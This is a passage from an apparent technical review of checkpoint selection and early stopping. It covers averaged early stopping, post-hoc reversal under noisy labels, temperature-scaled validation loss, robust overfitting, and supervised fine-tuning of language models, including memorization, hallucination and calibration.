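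Averaged early stopping is simpler and needs no extra labels. It takes k evenly spaced checkpoints from the last 60% of the run and averages the probabilities they give to the final label ŷ:

confidence(x) = (1/k) Σ p_i(ŷ | x)

Suppose the last checkpoint labels two photographs with 0.99 confidence each. If three checkpoints gave the first label probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, its average is 0.97. If they gave the second label 0.30, 0.80 and 0.99, its average is 0.70. The second average is lower because the network learned that label late, a difference that the last checkpoint's confidence doesn't show.

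Geifman and colleagues tested the averaging method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table shows E-AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The last column is for an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks.

| Dataset | Last checkpoint's confidence | Average over 30 checkpoints | Reduction | Ensemble of separate networks |
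|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.78 | 4.49 | 6.1% | **3.74** |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.97 | 39.90 | 21.7% | **34.73** |
| SVHN | 4.24 | 3.77 | 11.1% | **3.69** |
| ImageNet | 99.68 | 96.09 | 3.6% | **90.95** |

Pointwise early stopping gave similar reductions, from 2.3% on ImageNet to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, but required much more computation. The averaging method also improved the ensemble's own confidence on all four datasets, by 2.3% to 11.5%. It helped in 39 of 42 comparisons, which covered four ways of measuring confidence and averages of 10, 30 or 50 checkpoints. The three comparisons where it didn't help all used only 10 checkpoints.

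Geifman and colleagues used Platt scaling to recalibrate both the last checkpoint's confidence and the 30-checkpoint average. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that turns scores into probabilities. The average still had a lower loss on every dataset. The loss fell from 0.539 to 0.430 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.511 to 0.504 on ImageNet.

The gains on ImageNet, the largest and hardest of the four datasets, are therefore small, and averaging over 30 checkpoints requires storing 30 copies of the network and passing every new image through all of them. Anyone willing to do this could also consider an ensemble of separate networks, which ranked answers better on all four datasets but takes more compute to train.

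*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) uses the labels that intermediate checkpoints predict instead of their probabilities. Its method abstains on an input when checkpoints from late in training still disagree with the final model's label. As with Geifman and colleagues, the final model supplies the answer, and earlier checkpoints only help decide whether to trust it.

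### The best checkpoint changes after averaging

A developer who plans to modify a model after training can choose the checkpoint before or after the modification. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, showed that these two orders often lead to different choices. They studied three modifications:

- Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on validation data.
- Weight averaging, which builds one network from the mean weights of all checkpoints from the first epoch up to a chosen epoch.
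- Ensembling, which runs several separately trained networks and averages their temperature-scaled scores.

The usual practice, which they call naive selection, is to find the best single checkpoint and then apply the modifications. Their alternative, post-hoc selection, applies the modifications at every epoch and picks the epoch with the best modified model. The two differ when there is what they call a post-hoc reversal, meaning that epoch s is no better than epoch t before the modification but better after it:

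loss(s) ≥ loss(t), but modified loss(s) < modified loss(t)

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-N, which has the same photographs as CIFAR but adds labels from human annotators. One set of labels is the original, which is presumably correct. Another uses the majority vote of three annotators and is wrong on about 9% of images. A single annotator's labels are wrong on about 17%. The worst set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three annotators gave one, and is wrong on about 40%. The validation and test labels contain the same kinds of errors, so even a perfect classifier would have a high measured error rate on the noisiest set.

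Ranjan and colleagues trained eight networks for 100 epochs on each set, and eight for 50 epochs on FMoW, a collection of satellite images in 62 categories of land use. The table shows which epoch each method selected by validation loss, and the test loss after weight averaging, ensembling and temperature scaling. The epochs for the naive method are averages over the eight runs.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Epoch, naive | Epoch, post-hoc | Final loss, naive | Final loss, post-hoc |
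|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | about 0% | 90 | 100 | 0.234 | **0.233** |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 10 | 53 | 0.608 | **0.543** |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 17% | 8 | 31 | 0.916 | **0.859** |
| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40% | 8 | 25 | 1.437 | **1.399** |
| FMoW | low | 2 | 50 | 1.494 | **1.305** |

The largest change was on the satellite images. A typical single network had a test loss of 1.583 at epoch 2 and 2.831 at epoch 50, so anyone comparing single checkpoints would reject epoch 50. After all three modifications, the model built from the full 50 epochs was clearly better. When Ranjan and colleagues selected by error rate instead of loss, post-hoc selection gave a final error of 34.93%, compared with 37.95% for naive selection.

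The advantage was larger when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. In that version of FMoW, post-hoc selection reduced the error from 46.74% to 41.56%. The validation images were also shifted, though, so this doesn't show what happens when a developer has no examples of the new conditions.

Developers can benefit without running eight networks, because weight averaging produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary checkpoint. On the labels from one annotator, the best single checkpoint had an error of 28.63%. Averaging and temperature scaling reduced the error to 27.13% with naive selection and 24.84% with post-hoc selection. On the original labels, the selection method made almost no difference.

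### Why wrong labels matter

When many training labels are wrong, a network memorizes the wrong labels while it is still learning useful patterns from the correctly labeled images. The memorization can make the network worse overall on new images. Naive selection then picks an early checkpoint, from before the network has learned everything useful.

Averaging can separate the two processes because memorized errors are less stable. On the set with 40% wrong labels, Ranjan and colleagues found that the network's predictions changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often for mislabeled training images as for correctly labeled ones. An average over many epochs keeps what the checkpoints have in common and cancels much of what fluctuates. In the epochs where the reversal occurred, the averaged network fitted the correct labels better than a single checkpoint did, and the wrong labels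 worse.

They illustrated the same effect with small networks trained to separate two spirals of points, with 20% of the training labels flipped at random. Between epochs 440 and 1,000, the individual networks got worse as their boundaries grew spikes around the mislabeled points. The spikes were in different places in different networks, so an ensemble of 16 smoothed most of them out and improved slightly. The demonstration was somewhat artificial, since each network trained on a different random half of the data to make the networks differ.

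This can happen even when labels are correct. The FMoW labels are mostly accurate, but a satellite image often doesn't show whether a building is, for example, a school. A network that fits such labels perfectly has to memorize details that won't help it classify new images.

Temperature scaling removes the overconfidence that develops late in training. On the noisiest labels, the fitted temperature rose during training, as the theory predicts. Averaging reduces memorization, which also grows during training, so both modifications help later checkpoints most.

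On the three noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the best averaging window ended between epochs 25 and 53 of 100. The checkpoint at the end of the window also isn't good by itself. For the majority-vote labels, the single checkpoint at epoch 53 had a loss of 0.977, compared with 0.722 at the naive choice. The evidence supports releasing an average that includes late checkpoints, but gives no reason to release an unmodified late checkpoint of a model trained on a noisy dataset.

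Selecting by error rate sometimes moved the choice earlier. With the majority-vote labels, the best single checkpoint by error came at about epoch 94, but the best averaged and ensembled model used checkpoints only up to epoch 58. This made little difference to the final error, which was 15.74% instead of 15.88%.

Post-hoc selection also made little difference on several datasets outside image recognition. Across five prediction tasks based on US census data, it lowered the loss by at most 0.005. On a task that assigns Reddit discussions to one of 11 forums, it raised the error from 50.34% to 51.26%. *Post-Hoc Reversal* suggests that post-hoc selection may do worse in such cases because it uses the same epoch for all eight networks, or because the validation and test data differ. According to the paper's limitations section, post-hoc selection should match naive selection when labels are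 clean, when training includes strong measures against overfitting, or when the data are so plentiful that examples rarely repeat.

### A test on instruction tuning

In their one experiment on a language model, Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, eight times on 8,850 conversations from the Guanaco dataset. They measured perplexity, token error and performance on MMLU. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Token error is the share of next tokens for which the model's top prediction was wrong. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

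| Model | Selection | Perplexity | Token error | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single checkpoint | – | 3.756 | 32.84% | 46.64% |
| Weight average, temperature-scaled | Naive | 3.471 | 30.81% | 46.78% |
| Weight average, temperature-scaled | Post-hoc | 3.461 | 29.68% | 47.03% |
| Ensemble of eight weight averages, temperature-scaled | Naive | 3.245 | 30.16% | 47.23% |
| Ensemble of eight weight averages, temperature-scaled | Post-hoc | **3.142** | **28.93%** | **47.54%** |

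With the ensemble, naive selection raised MMLU accuracy by 0.59 points over the single checkpoint, and post-hoc selection raised it by 0.90 points. The 0.31-point difference is weak evidence by itself because individual runs varied a lot, but the lower perplexity and token error make the overall result more convincing.

The reversals happened early. Between the first and second epochs, single checkpoints got worse on perplexity and token error while the modified models improved, and the same happened on MMLU between the second and third epochs. With so few epochs, the saving interval also matters. Saving a checkpoint every 0.7 epochs gave the best MMLU score, because longer intervals left too few checkpoints to average and shorter ones included too many weak early checkpoints. When Ranjan and colleagues saved every 0.1 epochs, the best stopping point moved about two epochs later.

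For a deployed chatbot, the rows for the weight average are probably more relevant than the ensemble rows, because an ensemble of eight models needs about eight times as much computation per token as a single model. Without the ensemble, post-hoc selection added only 0.25 points on MMLU.

### Selecting by loss after temperature scaling

The experiments above change several things at once. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) varied only the validation measure used to select a checkpoint. They applied temperature scaling to every selected checkpoint and compared the test results, so any difference comes from the choice of checkpoint.

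Selecting by the corrected loss is a practical way to select by refinement error, and fitting one temperature after each epoch takes little time. With the logarithmic loss, the validation loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it has a single valley, and a search that repeatedly halves the interval finds the best value. Berta and colleagues fitted the temperature and measured the corrected loss on the same validation examples. Using cross-validation to keep the two sets separate worked no better, probably because a single fitted number can't overfit much.

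For images, they trained two kinds of networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ten runs of 300 epochs for each combination. They held out 10% of the training images for validation. The table shows the average results for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, after temperature scaling.

| Measure used to select the epoch | Test loss, CIFAR-10 | Test loss, CIFAR-100 | Test loss, SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
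|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.161 | 1.015 | 0.120 | 73.2% |
| Validation Brier score | **0.154** | 1.014 | **0.118** | 73.1% |
| Validation accuracy | 0.155 | 1.001 | 0.124 | 73.1% |
| Validation loss after temperature scaling | **0.154** | **0.983** | 0.119 | 73.0% |

On CIFAR-100, selecting by the corrected loss gave a test loss about 3% lower than selecting by the raw loss, and just under 2% lower than selecting by accuracy. The ECE fell from 0.019 to 0.016. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from more informative probabilities rather than more correct predictions. The pattern was almost the same for a wider network, which had a test loss of 0.771 when selecting by the corrected loss, 0.798 by the raw loss and 0.791 by accuracy.

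The differences on SVHN were within the uncertainty of the averages. On CIFAR-10, the three alternatives to the raw loss worked about equally well and also raised accuracy by half a point. So the Brier score is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't want to fit a temperature every epoch, although on CIFAR-100 it did no better than the raw loss. Berta and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and regularization strength also affected the size of the gain.

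They then tested the same idea on 196 datasets of tabular data, such as medical or financial records. They used three models: a simple neural network, a more refined one called RealMLP, and XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost has no epochs, but one can stop training after any number of trees. For each dataset, they tried 30 random training settings and used the same validation measure to choose both the settings and the stopping point.

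On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, selecting by the corrected loss usually gave a lower test loss than selecting by the raw loss, and often better accuracy. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor loss, even after temperature scaling, probably because accuracy ignores most of the information in the probabilities.

The advantage appeared at around 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. Smaller datasets gave no clear result. With fewer validation examples, chance can easily outweigh a difference of a few percent. This limits anyone who selects a checkpoint using a small set of expensive test cases.

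With the default training settings, selecting by raw loss gave the earliest stopping points on average. Selecting by Brier score or by loss after temperature scaling gave later ones, and selecting by accuracy gave points late in training. This agrees with the theoretical case in which calibration peaks before refinement.

### Selecting a checkpoint and stopping a run are different

Selecting the best checkpoint from a finished run is easier than deciding during the run when to stop. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. In one procedure, they completed every run and then selected the checkpoint with the best validation score. In the other, they stopped each run early by a patience rule.

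They varied the loss used for training, the measure used on the validation set, and the final goal. The goal was accuracy, macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient; the last two give a fuller picture when some classes are rare. For each choice, they compared the selected checkpoint's test score with the best test score from any epoch of the full run. For example, if the selected checkpoint scores 90% and the best one 92%, the relative gap is about 2%.

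No validation measure was best in every setting. With completed runs, selecting by the measure the developer cares about often worked at least as well as selecting by a loss, so a developer who cares about accuracy could reasonably select by validation accuracy. When the same measure also decided when to stop training, the ranking of the measures often changed, and selecting by accuracy or a similar score could leave a larger gap. Using the same loss for training and validation helped in some settings but not consistently.

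A likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. With 200 validation examples, it can only change by half a percentage point at a time, so it may stay flat for several epochs while the network is still improving. A stopping rule can then reach its patience limit and end training before the best checkpoint exists. Validation loss responds to smaller changes, though overconfidence late in training can make it rise too soon.

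These results are compatible with those of Berta and colleagues, who measured the quality of the probabilities. None of the goals in *Don't stop me now* depends on confidence, so a checkpoint with terrible calibration could have a gap of zero. Berta and colleagues also chose from complete runs, so their results support using the corrected loss to rank saved checkpoints but are weaker evidence for using it to end a run early. Ranjan and colleagues do recommend the corrected loss for early stopping when it is combined with weight averaging, because the averaged curves are much smoother than those of single checkpoints.

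The gap measured by Apicella and colleagues is also somewhat pessimistic. Their reference score is the best of many test scores, which selection optimism inflates, so no developer could have reached it and even an ideal rule would usually show a gap. This affects all the rules they compared and shouldn't change the comparison much.

### Robust overfitting

In the experiments so far, the damage done by long training has been small or mostly repairable, but this is not the case in adversarial training, which trains a network to resist attacks. For each training image, the program searches for a tiny change that increases the network's loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. Researchers measure the result by the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after an attacker has altered them in this way.

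Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error started rising partway through training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet, while robust training error kept falling. Training with the basic method and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust validation error matched nearly all the improvements reported for newer training algorithms. Some of those algorithms may therefore have looked better mainly because researchers had compared them with the basic method's overfitted last checkpoint.

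Temperature scaling can't fix this kind of overfitting, because an attack that causes a wrong label before scaling causes the same wrong label afterward. The developer has to choose a different checkpoint or change the training.

The validation test also has to include the attack. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary images may not have the best accuracy on altered ones, and a validation set of ordinary images can't show that the robust error has started to rise. Even a validation set with attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and another checkpoint could do better against a different attack.

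### What carries over to language models

The classifier results apply most directly when a language model chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice exam or the labels "safe" and "unsafe" for a message. The model gives each option a probability, so a developer can compute its loss, temperature and ranking just as for an image classifier. If the raw validation loss starts to rise during supervised fine-tuning, the classifier experiments suggest checking the loss after temperature scaling before rejecting the later checkpoints.

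Confidence is harder to measure in free text because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and a sentence may have a low probability only because other phrasings were possible. Ranjan and colleagues used one temperature for every token, which improves the average prediction of the next token but doesn't give the probability that a whole answer is true. Measuring that requires a separate method, such as asking the model for its confidence or comparing several of its answers.

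Temperature scaling can also do harm when a model writes text by sampling, because it changes what the model writes. A classifier reports its highest-scoring class, which is the same at any temperature, but a chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities. A developer can avoid this problem by using the fitted temperature only to calculate confidence and leaving the sampling temperature unchanged.

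The method of Geifman and colleagues would work in principle, since an earlier checkpoint can compute the probability of an answer written by the last one. But with 30 checkpoints, this means storing and running 30 large models. That might be practical for occasional decisions with serious consequences, but probably not for every message to a chatbot. Weight averaging avoids this problem because it produces a single model.

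Averaging could also be less effective against harmful behavior than against wrong labels. It worked on noisy data because the memorized errors changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. If fine-tuning consistently teaches a model to flatter its users or help with dangerous requests, most late checkpoints will share that behavior, and averaging them will presumably preserve it. The classifier experiments didn't test this, because their labels only gave the category of an image, review or record.

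## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning of language models

A language model's answers can keep improving during supervised fine-tuning after its validation loss has started to rise. OpenAI saw this when it fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by people, the first step in building InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the models were overfitting on validation loss after one epoch, but further epochs still improved both the ratings people gave the answers and the score from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. OpenAI therefore chose its final fine-tuned model by reward-model score on the validation set.

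Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found the same pattern in a newer model. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1-8B for ten epochs on 10,000 general instructions and tested it on the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which another language model compares its answers with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval corrects for the judging model's preference for long answers. Perplexity was lowest after epoch 1, when the fine-tuned model won 5.9% of the comparisons. By epoch 6, perplexity had more than doubled, but the model won 11.6%.

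The two measures diverge partly because the loss depends on one reference text, so a model that would answer correctly in different words gets a high loss. Overconfidence raises the loss further. The experiment with LLaMA-2-7B in *Post-Hoc Reversal* suggested that a developer can undo some of this effect after training.

### Selection rules compared with the last checkpoint

If loss is a poor guide, a developer can choose a checkpoint by the quality of its answers or keep the last one. Chang and colleagues compared these options on 60 finished runs in mathematics. The runs covered 19 configurations, each a combination of model, task, training length and training method. The models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Most runs made about three passes through roughly 2,700 examples and produced 10 or 11 checkpoints. Around 300 further examples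 were used for validation. The test questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or from the harder MATH dataset.

Chang and colleagues applied three rules to the same checkpoints:

- **Loss.** Keep the checkpoint with the lowest average loss per token on the reference solutions.
- **Accuracy.** Have each checkpoint write its own solutions, and keep the one with the most correct final answers.
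- **Agreement.** For each problem, find the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. Keep the checkpoint that gives the most common answer most often.

The agreement rule does not need an answer key. If seven of ten checkpoints answer 42, each of those seven scores a point on that problem, whether or not 42 is correct.

The table shows the results on test questions not used in the selection. The numbers are differences in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column compares the full validation set with a set of only 32 examples.

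| Rule | Gain from more validation data | Gain over selecting by loss | Gain over the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The columns test three claims about a selection rule: that more validation data improves it, that it beats selecting by loss, and that it beats keeping the last checkpoint. The evidence supports the first two for both the accuracy and agreement rules, but not the third. On average, selecting by loss scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint, while selecting by accuracy scored 0.01 points above it. Comparing only those two rules would show an improvement of 0.71 points from selecting by accuracy, even though keeping the last checkpoint did about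 as well and needed no validation data.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the two choices are equally good, because selecting by accuracy could still be better or worse than the last checkpoint by about a third of a point on average. Results also varied between configurations in a way the average doesn't show. Selecting by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in nine of them and did worse in ten.

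Chang and colleagues then repeated the experiment on questions about everyday situations and general knowledge. They fixed the procedure before training 12 new models, used 1,024 validation questions, and chose every checkpoint before running the 4,000 test questions. The accuracy and agreement rules scored 1.05 and 1.08 points higher than selecting by loss. Their gains over the last checkpoint were only 0.09 and 0.12 points, and both intervals again included zero. Selecting by loss scored 0.96 points lower than the last checkpoint.

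Selecting by loss wasn't clearly worse in every experiment. When Chang and colleagues built a larger GSM8K validation set for 12 of the existing runs, the loss rule was only 0.10 points behind the last checkpoint, with an interval from −0.97 to 1.36. The accuracy rule was 0.35 points ahead, but its interval also included zero.

The last checkpoint may have done well partly because the learning rate in these runs fell steadily until the end. Training was still making larger changes to the weights when the earlier checkpoints were saved, so they may have been less settled. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also compared only the accuracy of the answers, so a checkpoint that matched the last one on accuracy could still have differed from it in calibration or in how readily it would help with a crime.

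### Selection optimism

The checkpoints in a run often seem to differ enough to make selection worthwhile. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 points. The checkpoint with the best test score beat the last one by 0.97 points on average. This probably overstates the gain from selection, because the best checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same questions.

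Chang and colleagues repeated their split-half test 200 times to estimate how much of the advantage was luck. On the half used for selection, the most accurate checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points. On the other half, it was ahead by only 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from measuring the checkpoint on the same data used to select it.

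A rough calculation shows why. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good, but on 10% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. Half of the GSM8K test set is about 660 questions. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, in other words its typical random variation, is then:

√(0.10 / 660) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

With ten candidates, one will often lead by a point or more through luck alone. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The developer would need about 44,000 questions for a true advantage of 0.3 points to be twice the standard error.

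The agreement rule had less of this problem, perhaps because it doesn't use the correct answers and so can't directly favor a checkpoint for lucky guesses. Its gain fell from 0.28 points on the selection half to −0.03 on the other half.

The same problem affects safety tests. If a developer tests ten checkpoints on 200 harmful requests and keeps the one that complies least often, some of its advantage is probably luck. Testing that checkpoint on new requests gives a fairer estimate of the risk.

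### What accuracy misses

Two checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy can still behave differently. In one such case, which Ruan and colleagues call over-memorization, the model has memorized its training examples so thoroughly that it has high perplexity on new ones but still answers most of them correctly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. On GSM8K, the later checkpoint had about 4.5 times the perplexity of the earlier one but slightly higher accuracy.

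| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | **76.4%** |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | **74.1%** | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar tests | **60.2%** | 58.1% |
| Expected calibration error | **0.145** | 0.204 |
| Attacker's score for recognizing training examples | **58.5** | 72.2 |

For the second row, Ruan and colleagues added a harmless sentence to each prompt, such as a remark that the model and user would solve the problem together. This lowered the later checkpoint's score by 4 points and the earlier one's by 1.5. The last row measures privacy by how well an attacker can tell from the model's loss whether a problem was in the training data. A score of 50 means the attacker is guessing, and 100 means perfect separation of training problems from others.

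Calibration was also worse at epoch 10. Ruan and colleagues defined an answer's confidence as the average probability of its tokens, and most of the later checkpoint's answers had a confidence above 0.9. Temperature scaling might have removed some of the difference in calibration, since the comparison used the raw probabilities.

It probably would not have removed all the effects of memorization. When each checkpoint made three or more attempts at a problem, the earlier one was more likely to get at least one right because its attempts varied more. Ruan and colleagues also sampled from the later checkpoint at temperatures up to 2 and used a separate model to pick its best attempt, but the later checkpoint still did worse than the earlier one.

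They explain memorization by the way the loss treats alternatives. For each possible next token j, training adjusts the raw score in proportion to:

p(j) − 1 if j is the token in the reference solution, and p(j) otherwise

At each step of the solution, training raises the score of the reference token and lowers the scores of all others, including those that would start another correct solution. After many epochs, the model can still solve the problem the way it has memorized but is much less likely to try any other way.

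The evidence suggests harm, but the differences in accuracy are small and come from one pair of checkpoints. One science test accounts for almost half of the total drop across the six less familiar tests. The learning rate was also high. At a tenth of that rate, perplexity stayed fairly low for ten epochs, although it rose when training continued to epoch 20.

Ruan and colleagues then checked which epoch a developer would choose by validation perplexity and which by validation accuracy. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and a variant called PiSSA. In the next table, "familiar tests" are GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the training data. The averages on other tests are higher than in the previous table, apparently because they leave out the difficult science test.

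| Method | Selected by | Epoch | Accuracy, familiar tests | Accuracy, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | **70.56%** |
| LoRA | Accuracy | 9 | **53.00%** | 67.88% |
| PiSSA | Perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
| PiSSA | Accuracy | 10 | **51.40%** | **65.52%** |

With LoRA, the developer has to trade performance on familiar problems against performance on others. With PiSSA, selecting by perplexity lowered scores on familiar tests by 3 points and didn't raise them on other tests. With both methods, the first epoch was best for the other tests, but neither rule selected it. Both rules used validation problems similar to the training data, which can't show how a checkpoint will perform on different problems.

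Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity is within a limit that they leave to the developer. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 worked better than either checkpoint alone, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six less familiar tests. Averaging may therefore keep some of the benefit of longer training without all of the memorization.

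### When validation loss is a good guide

Loss still works well for some comparisons. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) tested it on four business tasks from customers of Baseten, an AI infrastructure company. The researchers trained models on 5,000 examples for one epoch with various learning rates and batch sizes, then scored them with each task's own evaluation. For a given model, dataset and training method, a lower loss usually meant a better score. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always meant a better score.

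The relationship did not hold when the number of epochs varied. With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, yet the task scores stayed level or improved. These findings are compatible if high loss has different causes. After one epoch, the model may have learned too little, or a high learning rate may have made training unstable. After eight, high loss may mostly reflect overconfidence in particular wordings.

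Longer training sometimes made models worse at following instructions outside the task. O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the cases. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained on a customer-support task, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. A developer who looked only at the task score would have had no reason to prefer the earlier model.

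The task scores may be somewhat too high. A language model had revised the training examples until they passed the same evaluation that later scored the fine-tuned models, so models that imitated the examples closely were likely to score well. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat IFEval as a check from outside the task.

Each number of epochs in this experiment was a separate run, with a learning rate that fell to a low value by the end. The two-epoch result therefore comes from the last checkpoint of a two-epoch run. A checkpoint saved at epoch 2 of an eight-epoch run would have missed the reduction in learning rate. In a single extra run, O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs. The validation loss was almost the same as with a falling rate (0.13 compared with 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. If eight epochs turn out to be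 too many, a new two-epoch run with its own learning-rate schedule may be better than an early checkpoint from the long run.

In one-epoch runs, the last checkpoint's loss was usually close to the lowest in the run. Only 24 of 682 LoRA runs ended with a loss well above their lowest, and all 24 used the highest learning rate tested. When O'Neill and colleagues kept that rate constant, the final loss was 1.7 to 5.0 above the run's lowest. An earlier checkpoint is clearly better after a failure like that, although a lower learning rate would have prevented the failure.

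Developers also shouldn't use loss to compare release candidates built from different original models. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but got worse scores from the judges.

### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Fine-tuning for many epochs can also make a model worse at recalling facts it had already learned, especially if the examples contain facts that are new to it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as who founded an organization.

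To test what the model knew, the researchers first asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the model's top answer was right in all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and compared two checkpoints. The first had the best validation accuracy and came after 5 to 10 epochs. The second came after 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer.

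When the model already knew half the facts in the fine-tuning data, the best checkpoint had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As the model learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat this fall as a measure of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact.

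| Training facts | Test accuracy, best checkpoint | Test accuracy, epoch 50 | Highly known facts, best checkpoint | Highly known facts, epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix (36% unknown) | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Only unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of the highly known test questions wrong. A linear formula summarizes the results for all the mixtures:

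test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. In a dataset that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples raises U from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. The negative effect also appeared on types of questions absent from the training data, so learning where an unfamiliar place is can make the model worse at answering who founded a company.

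Early stopping avoided most of this damage. Removing the unknown examples also worked. Accuracy at the best checkpoint was almost unchanged, and it fell very little by epoch 50. Another remedy was to keep the unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions at the best checkpoint and got 61.8% of those right. At epoch 50 it answered 55.6%, with the same accuracy, so the choice of checkpoint mattered much less.

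Most developers would train for far fewer than fifty epochs, and the drop with the natural mix was only 1.7 points. The experiments also covered only one model and very short answers. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well when a model learns many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

Later work also links new facts to hallucination, but gives a reason to doubt that early stopping is enough. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly damaged the model's pre-trained knowledge of other people, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped. If the damage comes first, no checkpoint has the new knowledge without the damage. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best checkpoint still answered over 95%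 of highly known questions correctly, even when every training fact was unknown to the model.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work that offers a possible mechanism for such hallucinations. After a model learns new facts, the names in the new answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, so the model may give them as answers to the wrong questions.

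### Calibration from epoch to epoch

Removing unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data may worsen calibration. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) found that examples consistent with what a model already knows tend to make it overconfident, while new knowledge helps its calibration. This fits the theory that overconfidence grows once a model gets its training examples right. A developer who removes unfamiliar facts to reduce hallucinations should therefore also check calibration.

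The few studies that follow calibration during fine-tuning mostly favor earlier checkpoints. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on image classification and multiple-choice questions, and found that the early model was better calibrated. Later training added little accuracy but much more calibration error. Their method continues training but uses the early model's predictions to keep the later ones from becoming too confident; they don't propose releasing the early model itself. For a developer choosing between existing checkpoints, temperature scaling may still reverse the calibration ranking, as it did with image classifiers.

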